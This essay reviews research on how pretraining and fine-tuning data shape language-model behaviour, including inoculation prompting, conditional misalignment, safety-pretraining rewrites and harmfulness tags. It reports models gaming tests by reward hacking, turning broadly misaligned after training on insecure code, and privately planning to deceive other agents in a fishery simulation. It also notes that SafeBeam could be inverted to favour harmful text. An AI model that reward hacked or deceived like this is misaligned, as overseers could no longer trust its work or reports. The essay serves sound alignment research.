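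Models acquire these voices early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in a model's activity that correspond to traits such as evil and impoliteness, using copies of the open model OLMo-3 7B saved at different points in pretraining. They could extract working directions after 0.22% of pretraining, and the effect of the "evil" direction leveled off by about 12 billion tokens. Directions from the unfinished base model still steered the finished assistant. Post-training weakened some of these traits but reused the directions formed in pretraining.

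This suggests that cleaning most of a model's data may not keep a hostile voice out of it. Suppose a developer removes or rewrites 99% of the hostile text in a 5-trillion-token run. The run would still contain as much hostile text as 50 billion tokens of uncleaned data, which is about four times the amount of data after which "evil" leveled off in OLMo-3. The comparison is rough, because a model may learn less from hostile text when it is spread so thinly, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues didn't vary the training data. Still, making a model less likely to use the voice seems a more realistic aim than making it unable to.

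### Using words and mentioning them

A text that explains a sneer by quoting it contains two voices, the writer's and that of the person quoted. Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Vermin carry disease" uses the word "vermin", while "'Vermin' has six letters" mentions it. People also mention a word when they attribute it to someone else, as in "He called them vermin". Reframing turns uses of harmful language into mentions.

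Many of the documents that most activated GPT-4o's toxic persona feature quote harmful speech without endorsing it. One is an article that quotes captured German airmen joking about the people they had attacked, and introduces the transcripts as disturbing. Another is a news story about an Australian award for the worst sexist remarks of the year. We would expect the feature to respond to such quotes, because the model has to predict what the quoted speaker says next. This response doesn't show that training on the article about the airmen would make a model crueler, but it does mean that the model can still represent a quoted speaker's voice when the surrounding text condemns it.

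A second hint comes from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who had base models continue third-person descriptions of a man called Alex who intends to cause harm, because base models don't follow instructions to be evil. The direction they extracted from text about Alex made the finished assistant's own replies more evil. Describing a malicious character and speaking as one therefore seem to use some of the same mechanisms. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023) that found a similar link in training. A model was trained on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of it doing so. The model responded in German when told to act as Pangolin.

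Models respond differently to a statement and a report of it, but the difference can be small. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how probable a conclusion was before and after they read one more sentence. For example, wet ground and umbrellas probably mean that it has rained, but rain becomes less likely if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. Across 15 model setups, the new sentence moved the estimate in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points on average. Introducing it with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned" clearly reduced the movement in 13 of the setups, but only by 2 to 9 points. Trusting hearsay about a festival is often reasonable, and Jhang doesn't claim to know how large the reduction should be. The test also measures how models respond to a prompt, so it's only indirect evidence about training.

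Software that sorts training data also has trouble with this distinction. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether classifiers could tell hateful posts from counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge such posts and often repeat part of them. The toxicity score of Perspective API, the automatic rater from the SLUNG experiment, wrongly flagged 20% of the counterspeech as hateful and missed 37% of the hate speech. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% of the counterspeech. When asked directly whether the hateful words were used or mentioned, it mistook 20% of the mentions for uses. GPT-4 was more likely to flag a reply wrongly when it had misjudged use and mention. For hate speech and misinformation combined, it wrongly flagged 16% of replies in those cases, compared with 5% when it had judged correctly. Explaining the distinction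 in the prompt reduced the errors.

GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models very likely do better. But developers often filter web-scale data with small classifiers, and Mendu and colleagues' small classifier also had trouble with pages that report hateful words. A filter with this weakness removes some of the text from which a model can learn to discuss abuse without being abusive. When the same kind of classifier is used to grade a model's output, it also labels some explanations as toxic, which makes a model trained on explainers seem more toxic than it is.

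### How a quotation loses its frame

People online often leave out quotation marks, as Gligorić and colleagues note, so some mentions reach the training data with little to mark them as mentions. Others lose their context during training. Developers commonly join documents end to end and cut the result into windows of a fixed length, because training runs on sequences of equal size. The model can't see anything outside the current window. If a cut falls between "The following comments are examples of dehumanizing language" and the comments, the second window contains the abusive comments without the sentence that introduces them.

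If the cuts between windows fall at random, the chance that one separates the frame from the quotation is the distance between them divided by the window length. With a window of 4,096 tokens, that chance is about 7% when they are 300 tokens apart and about 0.2% when they are 10 tokens apart. Longer windows help, but a document can still be longer than the window. If a 20,000-token collection of extremist posts has one warning at the top and the window holds 8,192 tokens, the model trains on at least 59% of the collection without the warning.

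Even in an uncut document, a frame that comes after the harmful words gives no protection, because the model predicts each word only from the words before it. In "'They are vermin,' he said, and the court found him guilty of incitement", the model learns to predict "vermin" when only a quotation mark has indicated that somebody else is speaking. The model can learn from the verdict what kind of remark this was, much as it does from the moderator's note in SLUNG, but the verdict can't change the context in which the model learned to produce the remark.

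So a rewriter who wants to keep a quotation should put the frame shortly before it, and repeat the frame in long texts. Maini and colleagues' rule that each sentence must be safe on its own serves the same purpose. But even a visible frame may have little effect, as happened with the notices in Slocum and colleagues' experiment.

### Does quoting a slur make it harmless?

Slurs are a hard case because some philosophers deny that quotation removes their offense. Many newspapers won't print certain slurs even in a direct quotation, and many people object to hearing them read aloud from a court record. If the offense came from a slur's meaning, one would expect quotation to remove it, since a person who quotes a word doesn't apply it to anyone. Anderson and Lepore (2013), in *Slurring Words*, therefore look beyond meaning. In their view, a slur offends because people, above all members of the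 group it targets, have prohibited it, and quoting it still breaks the prohibition.

Critics object that this gets the order backwards, since people presumably prohibit a word because it is already demeaning. A new slur can wound before anyone has banned it. *Moral and Semantic Innocence* (Hom and May, 2013) defends a theory based on meaning and separates derogation from offense. Derogation depends on what a speaker says with the word, so a teacher who explains that a word is a slur derogates nobody. Offense is a reaction in the audience, and a quoted slur can provoke it without derogating anyone. That accounts for the newspapers' caution, although Anderson and Lepore could reply that it doesn't explain why the reaction is so regular, or why a polite synonym in the same quotation doesn't provoke it.

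The dispute matters for training data because it affects which outputs count as harmful. If Anderson and Lepore are right, a model that learns from explainers to quote slurs freely has learned to do something offensive, even when its explanations are good, and a classifier that flags those explanations isn't simply wrong. If Hom and May are right, such a model derogates nobody, though it may still upset its users. Neither view is about how a network stores a quoted word. Both are compatible with treating most counterspeech as harmless, because much of it repeats a hateful claim in ordinary words and contains no slur.

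A developer therefore has reasons to treat slurs differently from other abuse. Quoting an ordinary sneer in an explainer makes the sneer weaker evidence of a hostile author, as in the worked example, and does little harm if the frame stays close to the quote. Quoting a slur has the same benefit, but it also trains the model to write a word that may offend in any setting. The explainer could describe the slur instead of printing it, but a model that has never seen the word can't recognize it in a user's message. Masking the loss on the printed slur, as in SLUNG, might solve both problems, but nobody in the work discussed here has combined masking with reframing.

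## Does the framing decide what a model learns?

A consumer warning differs from the scam it replaces in wording, length and voice as well as framing. If a model trained on warnings behaves better than one trained on scams, any of these differences could be the reason. Code allows a cleaner comparison, because the same faulty program can be sabotage or a good answer, depending on what the user asked for.

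### The same code after a different request

Betley and colleagues made this comparison in 2025, in the paper that introduced emergent misalignment. In the training conversations, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes, a user asks for help with a Python program and an assistant replies with code that has a security hole. The user didn't ask for the hole, and the assistant doesn't mention it. GPT-4o learned from these conversations to write insecure code, but it also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. A second model graded its answers to eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck, and judged about 20% of them misaligned.

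Models trained on the same requests with secure code behaved normally. Betley and colleagues then kept the insecure replies and changed only the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a class. Models trained on this educational version did not become broadly misaligned either, although they had learned from the same insecure code. The proposed explanation is that a teaching request accounts for the code without any malice by the assistant or, in terms of the sum over voices, that the code is no longer evidence of a hostile author.

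Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that, on coding tasks, the educational models still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the teaching requests. When a system prompt mentioned teaching a class on cybersecurity, the educational models also gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, which the original model did not do with the same prompt.

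The teaching frame kept the bad behavior from spreading beyond code, but the model could still write insecure code and apparently still tended to. By analogy, a model trained on scam messages requested for a fraud-prevention class might not start behaving badly in other ways, but we would expect it to be able to write scams.

### Why a frame can work

Tan and colleagues treat the educational requests as one case of a general method they call inoculation prompting. The developer starts each training example with a short instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In their simplest demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. When the training instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model often wrote in capitals but answered in English. When the instruction asked for capitals instead,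 the model learned Spanish and used ordinary letters.

The instruction has to describe the trait. For the insecure code, a prompt about a malicious assistant and one about code with subtle errors each prevented most of the misalignment, but a similar prompt that said only that users often ask for code did not help. So a vague preface such as "The following text is from the internet" would probably do little to change what a model learns from a harmful web page.

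Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the training text less surprising. The mathematics of next-token prediction shows why this could matter. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible token a score $z$. If the token that really comes next has probability $p$, the slope of the usual loss $L = -\log p$ with respect to that token's score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

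As an invented example, suppose a model gives an insecure line of code a probability of 0.02 after an ordinary request and 0.9 after a request for a flawed example to use in teaching. The slope of the loss with respect to the line's score is −0.98 in the first case and −0.1 in the second, so training pushes the score up about ten times as hard after the ordinary request. After the teaching request, the model already predicts most of the text, so training puts less pressure on it to change its general behavior.

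This explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. When a prompt requests insecure code, that code is expected, so the model's habit of writing it should have weakened along with the broader misalignment, but it didn't. Tan and colleagues themselves say a more complete explanation is still missing.

Surprise may still help explain why a notice that documents are false often fails to stop a model from believing them. Slocum and colleagues also told the model to pretend that the false claims were true, and the same documents then no longer implanted the belief. One possible reason is that an instruction to pretend lets the model predict the documents without changing its beliefs, whereas a notice that the claims are false doesn't make the documents any easier to predict. If so, a rewriter who quotes a scam should explain why it is quoted, such as to help readers recognize the message, and not just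 disclaim it.

All of this evidence comes from fine-tuning models that were already assistants. These models have a well-established default character, which a teaching request can leave unchanged. A base model early in pretraining has no such default, and the experiments don't show whether a frame would work as well on such a model.

### When the frame becomes a trigger

The educational models may have learned the bad behavior, but only for situations that resemble their training. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on the educational data and asked the eight questions again, this time within a message about preparing materials for a class. In that setting, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned. When asked about women and men, one model replied that women belong in the kitchen, though it rejected fixed gender roles when asked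 without the teaching context. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either setting.

They also tested a different remedy, mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue in this test was a system prompt instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Model and training data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a cue from the training data |
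|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code that nobody requested | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code requested for teaching | near zero | 0.3 to 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

The comparison is rough because the cues differ between rows, but the teaching frame clearly did more than dilution. In GPT-4o, it removed nearly all of the misalignment, even with a cue, whereas mixing in ordinary chat mostly hid it. This somewhat supports reframing, because harmful text in a pretraining run is always diluted by a lot of harmless text. But the GPT-4.1 result shows that a clean score on ordinary questions isn't enough to confirm that a frame has worked.

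The cues that bring a behavior back can be hard to guess. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. The resulting models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the format of those 90 answers. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training lowered the rate to 1% or less in most runs, but the rate was close to 100% when the researchers used the same instruction at test time. Even with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the models gave their name as Hitler in many replies, though results varied widely between runs.

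This matters for harmful web text because teachers, moderators and worried parents ask about scams in the same consumer-warning language that explainers use. A behavior tied to that language would appear where people most need a good answer. But these experiments changed only what came before the bad replies and left the replies intact. A rewriter who paraphrases a scam and drops its wording gives the model less to reproduce when the cue appears.

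Explanations inside the training examples may help too. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, with an instruction that asked for them. When they repeated that instruction at test time, 18.4% of the model's answers to the eight questions were misaligned. The rate was 3.1% when the training examples included written reasoning, which typically noted that the user wanted a wrong answer. But the explanation can't account for the whole drop, because the rate was already down to 6.3% when the researchers generated the training answers with reasoning and then removed the reasoning.

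### Documents that describe bad conduct

In the code experiments, the model still practiced the harmful act, but an explainer can describe the act without demonstrating it. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, January 2025) tested whether such descriptions teach facts without changing behavior. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by overwriting the test that checks a program so that the program always passes.

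The researchers had a model write two large sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. One set describes Claude as a model that reward hacks whenever it can, and the other as one that never does. Both discuss reward hacking in general terms, without examples of Claude doing it. The researchers then continued pretraining several models on one set or the other and tested them on tasks with an incentive to cut corners.

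In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents that described Claude as a reward hacker, and fell to 3.5% after training on the documents that denied it instead. In a version of Claude Haiku, a smaller model, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. But one of the other models did not get worse with the first set, and another did not improve with the second.

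Training on the documents that denied reward hacking also made the largest model reason more often about maximizing its reward. It did so in 0.5% of cases before training, 2.2% after these documents, and 7.3% after the documents that described Claude as a reward hacker. Hu and colleagues think the increase to 2.2% occurred because some of the documents denying reward hacking argue that following the user's wishes is the best way to earn reward. The documents' stance moved the model's conduct in the intended direction, but their subject still affected its reasoning.

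Later training as an assistant removed the worst effects. Before that, with only minimal training in answer format, the Haiku model trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set of documents. Realistic assistant training brought the rate to zero or close to it and removed most of the increase in deception. Smaller effects sometimes remained, such as a greater tendency to tell users what they want to hear about politics. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and they used far more text on the subject, about 92 million and 150 million tokens, than a model would normally be trained on in one stretch at the end of pretraining.

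In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to test whether descriptions of AI have such effects in a more natural mixture. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the total. In these documents, AI systems face high-stakes choices and either misbehave or behave well.

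The researchers tested the models on short scenarios with two possible actions, such as whether an AI should make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. They had generated the synthetic documents from one group of scenarios and none from another group.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
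| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The held-out scenarios matter because each scenario in the first group had thousands of matching documents, from which a model could have learned the right answers almost directly. On the held-out scenarios, which had no matching documents, the good examples helped just as much and the bad examples had no effect. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the 45% and 51% may mean that those models had only weak preferences, but weak preferences are less likely to explain the drop to 9%.

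Each document about well-behaved AI puts an AI in a dangerous situation and explains why it avoided the harmful option. Like reframed text, it shows the model both the temptation and the reason for resisting it. Adding these documents to the web text worked much better than removing the subject. However, no model in the comparison was trained on rewritten versions of the bad documents, so the result supports adding good explanations but doesn't show what happens when they replace harmful pages.

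Much of the difference remained after the models received identical training as assistants. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, harmless and honest behavior, the model trained with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model that had read about badly behaved AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to correct in later training.

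These models are small by current standards, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The researchers trained only one model of each kind from scratch because each run was expensive. The good examples did not protect the models against emergent misalignment in their tests.

### Changing what a model says about a behavior

That failure fits with a more discouraging result from September 2026. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, asked whether training on documents in advance could have the same effect as an inoculation prompt. Earlier studies had found that models which learn to reward hack can become broadly misaligned, and that telling them during training that the hacking is acceptable prevents this. Jose and Stastny put that message into about 56,000 synthetic documents, which present reward hacking as a useful way for developers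 to find and fix weak tests.

The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, on these documents. By every measure of belief they tried, the model adopted the documents' view of reward hacking. It spoke well of reward hacking, kept to that view in a debate, and judged its own hacks more favorably. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The tasks were programming problems with faulty tests that the model could pass only by cheating, and it soon cheated nearly every time.

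Reading the documents beforehand did not prevent the misalignment and seems to have made it worse. On a combined scale where higher is worse, models that had read the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 after learning to cheat, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without them. Giving the same message as an instruction during the reinforcement learning that taught cheating, in an inoculation prompt, kept misalignment about as low as in models that never cheated.

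Documents could still shape later learning when they didn't conflict with an older association. In a separate test, Jose and Stastny used documents in which reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. Models trained on these documents that then learned to cheat also began to justify moral choices by their consequences, while learning to cheat without the documents had no such effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can form new associations more easily than break old ones, such as the link between cheating and malice that a model presumably picks up in pretraining.

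They tested a single model with about 200 million tokens of documents, a small fraction of the trillions of tokens in a large pretraining run. More documents, or documents mixed in from the start, might work better. The documents also approved of the conduct, unlike a consumer warning. Given these limits, the result isn't direct evidence against reframing. It is still a reason not to judge a reframed model by the opinions it states, because a model that describes scams as harmful and explains why may still generalize badly if later training rewards something close to a scam.

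*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports a similar result. Midtraining is a late stage of pretraining on more carefully chosen text, in this case text meant to instill good motivations. The effect did not last when as few as 2% of the later fine-tuning examples contradicted those motivations. The paper still found benefits when midtraining and fine-tuning worked together. Jose and Stastny also cite a study by OpenAI researchers in which the gains from such documents disappeared in more realistic tests. The lasting effect that Tice and colleagues found may therefore depend on later training that doesn't contradict it.

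### When does a description become an instruction?

The experiments by Hu, Tice and their colleagues used documents about AI systems, and an AI assistant might reasonably treat a description of AI assistants as a description of itself. It has no such reason to treat a page about a human con artist that way. If models copied only the behavior described in documents about AI, explainers about human wrongdoing would be fairly safe.

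Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, tested third-party descriptions by inventing characters with two unrelated traits and training models on 1,000 documents about each character. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having friends. After training on the documents about Ducky, the models never discouraged friendship. So far, this supports the idea that training on descriptions of third parties is safe.

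The researchers then fine-tuned the models to explain science like a rubber duck, using examples that didn't mention friendship. The models also began urging users to let their friendships drift away. Across three characters and two models, this trait, which was missing from the fine-tuning examples, appeared in 23 to 93% of answers. It never appeared in models that had the same fine-tuning without the documents. Fine-tuning on a similar but different trait, such as explaining science like a teacher, brought it out in at most 10% of answers. Using a system prompt to ask only for the harmless trait also brought out the other one in 45 to 56% of answers.

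A description of a third party can therefore leave a model's behavior unchanged until something makes the model act like that person. This could be a problem for explainers, because con artists share many traits with good assistants. An article that describes a fraudster as warm, attentive and quick to reply links fraud to traits that developers want in a model. The danger is probably smaller for real traits than for Ducky's, since a model has read about many warm people who aren't fraudsters, but no one else in its training data explains science like a rubber duck.

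Descriptions of people can also change a model's behavior without any such trigger. For *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) wrote sets of documents about how people use AI chatbots. The sets covered the same tasks but differed in the users' motives. In one set, users mostly wanted to help others, while in another they mostly wanted to exploit them. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on each set.

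The model that had read about exploitative users saw bad intentions behind 78% of harmless requests, compared with 2% or less for the other models. It also behaved worse in a simulated fishery, where five AI agents share a lake and can keep fishing indefinitely if each takes 10 tons a month. Groups of ordinary agents lasted the full year. When the researchers replaced one agent with the model that had read about exploitative users, all 15 groups ran out of fish early, and in every run that agent privately planned to mislead the others. When the replacement had read about helpful users instead, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year.

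The documents mention AI assistants, so the model might have been copying the assistants that helped the exploiters. To check, Kumar and colleagues made a version of the documents that left out nearly everything about how the assistants behaved, and the fishing groups still collapsed. They also trained a model on some of the documents about badly behaved AI from Tice and colleagues' experiment. That model overfished too, but 5 of its 15 groups survived the year, and it hardly ever planned to deceive anyone. Stories about people who suffer misfortunes through nobody's fault did not produce the suspicion, so a gloomy tone alone doesn't explain it.

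These results are evidence against a simple rule that models copy only behavior attributed to other AI models. Who a text is about seems to affect which behaviors change and how easily they appear. What the text presents as normal may matter too. Kumar and colleagues' documents describe exploitation as the main reason people use chatbots, whereas Hahm and colleagues' describe the habits of a single character. A model could generalize from Kumar and colleagues' documents to how everyone behaves, including whoever it is interacting with. This is only a possible explanation, because neither experiment varied how common the conduct was supposed to be.

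If it is right, a developer who rewrites harmful pages has to check what the whole collection implies about people. A model trained on millions of consumer warnings, and too few ordinary messages between parents and children, could learn that most texts from unknown numbers are scams, even if each warning says only that some are. It could then treat a real message from a daughter who has dropped her phone in the sink as a scam. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, when documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training tokens, the model accepted their account of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone.

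## What does rewriting harmful web text do to a model's behavior?

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues replaced harmful web pages with explanations of them, which the experiments with teaching requests and invented documents didn't do. They scored web pages for harm, rewrote the milder ones, turned the worst into refusals and moral lessons, and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of the results.

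### From harmful page to lesson

The scores run from 0 to 5, and a page's worst content sets its score:

| Score | Typical content | What the pipeline makes of the page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing inappropriate | Keeps it as it is |
| 1 | Mild swearing, mentions of alcohol | Rewrite |
| 2 | Minor insults, amateur medical or financial advice | Rewrite |
| 3 | Stereotypes about groups, brief mentions of weapons or crimes | Rewrite |
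| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed references to illegal acts | Refusal and moral lesson |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for illegal or harmful acts | Refusal and moral lesson |

Two classifiers score each page for harm, and the higher score counts. This catches more harmful pages but also sends some harmless ones to be rewritten. Small classifiers can make odd mistakes. One that Maini and colleagues tried gave a harm score of 4 to an article about self-adjusting sunglasses that opened with a joke about the end of the world.

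Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, rewrites each page using a prompt picked at random. The prompts specify formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a script for a teacher, a children's video, or a conversation between a parent and child, all for middle school students. The detailed prompts include instructions to keep the core ideas, explain why a sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence safe on its own. Simpler prompts had worked badly. When the researchers asked for a summary without explicit details, the model left out too much. They got the best results by asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud. The rewrites total more than 100 billion tokens.

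One published example starts from a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption describes two Black victims still hanging and a third on the ground, and says such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks about an old picture of people hanging from trees, and a parent explains that lynchings are a painful part of the country's history and often had to do with racism. The published part of the conversation leaves out Duluth, the year and the souvenirs, and adds trees that the caption doesn't mention.

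The rewrite of the lynching caption turns an explanation for adults into a gentler and vaguer one for children. The original caption already reports the lynchings without endorsing them, so this change differs from turning the message to Mom into a consumer warning. Many rewrites may be like the caption's, because scores 1 to 3 cover mostly mild material.

The message to Mom would probably score 4 or 5, so it wouldn't become a consumer warning. A model would instead turn it into a conversation in which someone asks for help with a fraud and an assistant declines, explains why, and perhaps suggests an alternative. Another prompt then has the model turn that conversation into an article for the moral education data, focusing on the ethical principle rather than the specific request. The article might therefore say that it is wrong to impersonate someone's child for money, without mentioning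 the new number or the urgent bill. So the pipeline doesn't reframe the worst pages by explaining what is in them.

### Tags that predict harm

Maini and colleagues also tried marking harmful text with a special token, the harmfulness tag. They inserted it at random in unsafe text, where it filled about 5% of the positions, and never in safe text. The model with tags therefore seems to have trained on some harmful text in its original wording, much as in conditional training.

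The model learns to predict the tag like any other token. Since the tag appears at about one position in 20 of unsafe text and nowhere else, a well-trained model should give it a probability of roughly

$$p(\text{tag next} \mid \text{text so far}) \approx 0.05 \times p(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{text so far})$$

This makes the tag a harm detector built into the model. SafeBeam, a decoding method, uses the tag while the model generates text. It keeps several unfinished continuations, extends each one, and discards the half with the highest tag probabilities. From the remaining half, it keeps the continuations to which the model assigns the highest probability.

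In an invented example, a model is continuing "Hi Mom, I dropped my phone in the sink". Two candidates are requests for money, with tag probabilities of 0.04 and 0.03, and two are dinner suggestions, with 0.002 and 0.001. SafeBeam drops the requests for money, even if the model assigns them a higher probability as continuations. But if all four candidates were requests for money, SafeBeam would still keep two of them.

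As with SLUNG, anyone who controls the decoding could turn the recognizer around, here by keeping the half with the highest tag probabilities.

### What the attack success rate measures

To compare the training mixtures, Maini and colleagues trained every model to be an assistant in nearly the same way, including on examples of refusals. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and gave them harmful requests from four standard collections. The attack success rate is the share of these requests that a model complies with, as judged by a classifier.

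The math problems matter because all the models refused most harmful requests right after their assistant training, which made the mixtures hard to tell apart. Even harmless fine-tuning tends to wear away refusals. It nearly quadrupled the attack success rate of the ordinary model. The comparison therefore mostly measures how well each model's refusals survive a little unrelated training:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after math training |
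|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewrites of pages with scores 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harmfulness tags and SafeBeam | about 8.4% |

Rewriting lowered the rate by 10.2 percentage points compared with deletion, but by only 5.2 points compared with leaving the web data alone. The other measures accounted for more than four fifths of the total fall from 38.8% to 8.4%. Maini and colleagues write that moral education brought the largest gain, but it lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than the refusals (8.5) or the last step (11.6).

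The last step is hard to interpret because it changed the pretraining data, the decoding and a small part of the assistant training at once. Maini and colleagues did show that the tags need to be introduced early. When they added the tags only during assistant training, the attack success rate after the math problems was about 30%.

The order of the steps also affects how much credit each one gets, because the refusals might have achieved some of what the rewrites did if the researchers had added them first. The full fall to 8.4% is far too large to be luck, but I would want to see the 5.2-point difference repeated before relying on it. If the test had 1,000 requests, the difference between two such rates would have a standard error of about 2 points, and variation between training runs would add to that.

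### What the rewrites may have taught

The rewrites are warm and simple, and some are conversations, so they resemble an assistant's replies more than most web pages do. This style could account for part of the gain. Researchers could test this by rewriting harmless pages with the same prompts and training a model on them, but the published comparison doesn't include such a model.

The classifier's rules could also favor models that have read many lessons. The classifier doesn't count an answer as a successful attack if it is vague, very short, or only discusses the harmful behavior. A model therefore passes if it responds to a request for a scam message by discussing scams. Most users would be better off with that answer, but the model may still be able to write the message. A clumsy attempt at the message may also pass, which matters with models this small.

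The attack success rate also doesn't measure how much toxic text a model writes unprompted. Maini and colleagues came closer to testing this by turning harmful requests into the beginnings of documents and having base models continue them. The attack success rate was 44% after ordinary pretraining and 11% after safety pretraining. But safety pretraining combines rewriting with other changes, so this comparison doesn't show what the rewrites did.

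The general tests provide little evidence that rewriting kept facts that deletion would lose. The average score was 42.8% with raw data, 42.7% with only the safest pages, and 43.5% with the rewrites added. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the model scored 33.0% with the rewrites, slightly below the 34.6% with only the safest pages. These tests probably contain few questions about lynchings or fraud, so the rewrites may still have taught facts that the tests didn't cover.

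The poor result for the safest pages has a partial parallel in image generation. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that fine-tuning image models on only safe data made all of them produce more unsafe pictures. In one set of models, the rate of unsafe pictures rose most in the model with the cleanest original data, from 16.6% to 25.3%. It rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points in the others.

### When should the rewritten text arrive?

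In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model should be trained on rewritten text from the start. This follow-up to *Safety Pretraining* is not an independent check, because all five researchers worked on both papers.

They again trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 600 billion tokens. One model got the rewrites and refusals from the beginning. Two others first read only safe pages, for 120 billion tokens (20% of the total) or 360 billion (60%), and a fourth read only safe pages throughout. The researchers did this both with and without harmfulness tags. The best starting point depended on the test and on how the model chose its words:

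| Test | Best start with ordinary decoding | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model continuing harmful prompts | After 20% or 60% | At 0% |
| Assistant before the math problems | After 20% or 60% | At 0% |
| Assistant after the math problems | After 20% | At 0% |
| Requests with an optimized jailbreak added | No clear difference | After 20% or 60% |

The jailbreaks in the last row are strings of characters that an automatic search tunes to make a particular model comply.

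Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning general language before safety lessons, whereas SafeBeam depends on a link between tag and harm that strengthens with long training. They acknowledge that models that started the lessons earlier were also trained on more rewritten text. They argue that timing matters apart from quantity, because the models trained on the most rewritten text weren't always the safest. But a moderate amount of rewritten text could also be best, and the experiment can't distinguish this from an effect of timing.

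The study also tested recognition by using a linear probe to separate 500 safe pages from 500 unsafe ones. Starting the rewrites and refusals earlier improved the probe slightly, and starting the tags earlier improved it more. In the SLUNG experiment, reading the original toxic sentences clearly improved recognition. Explanations may therefore teach a model less about what harmful text looks like than the text itself does, though the two experiments used different data and probes.

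Starting earlier didn't make the models less willing to answer harmless requests, except that they refused slightly more often with SafeBeam. Every version with rewrites also included refusals, so the study doesn't show when rewrites alone would work best. Each training run took about a week on 32 high-end processors, which helps explain why such comparisons are rare.

### Politer words for the same claim

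A developer can also remove the toxic words from a text while keeping its message. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Detoxification for LLM* with a method called Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification (HSPD). They instruct a model with 3 billion parameters to rewrite hateful posts. As it writes, a smaller model that they trained on hate speech also computes probabilities for the next word. HSPD then lowers the scores of the words whose probabilities are highest in the smaller model relative to the rewriting model.

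HSPD produces 18 versions of each post and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{Score} = \lambda\,(1 - t) + (1 - \lambda)\,s$$

Here $t$ is the version's toxicity, scored from 0 to 1 by an automatic rater called Detoxify. The similarity $s$ measures how much of the original meaning the version keeps. It is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model produces to represent each text's meaning. In the main experiments $\lambda$ was 0.5, so toxicity and similarity counted equally.

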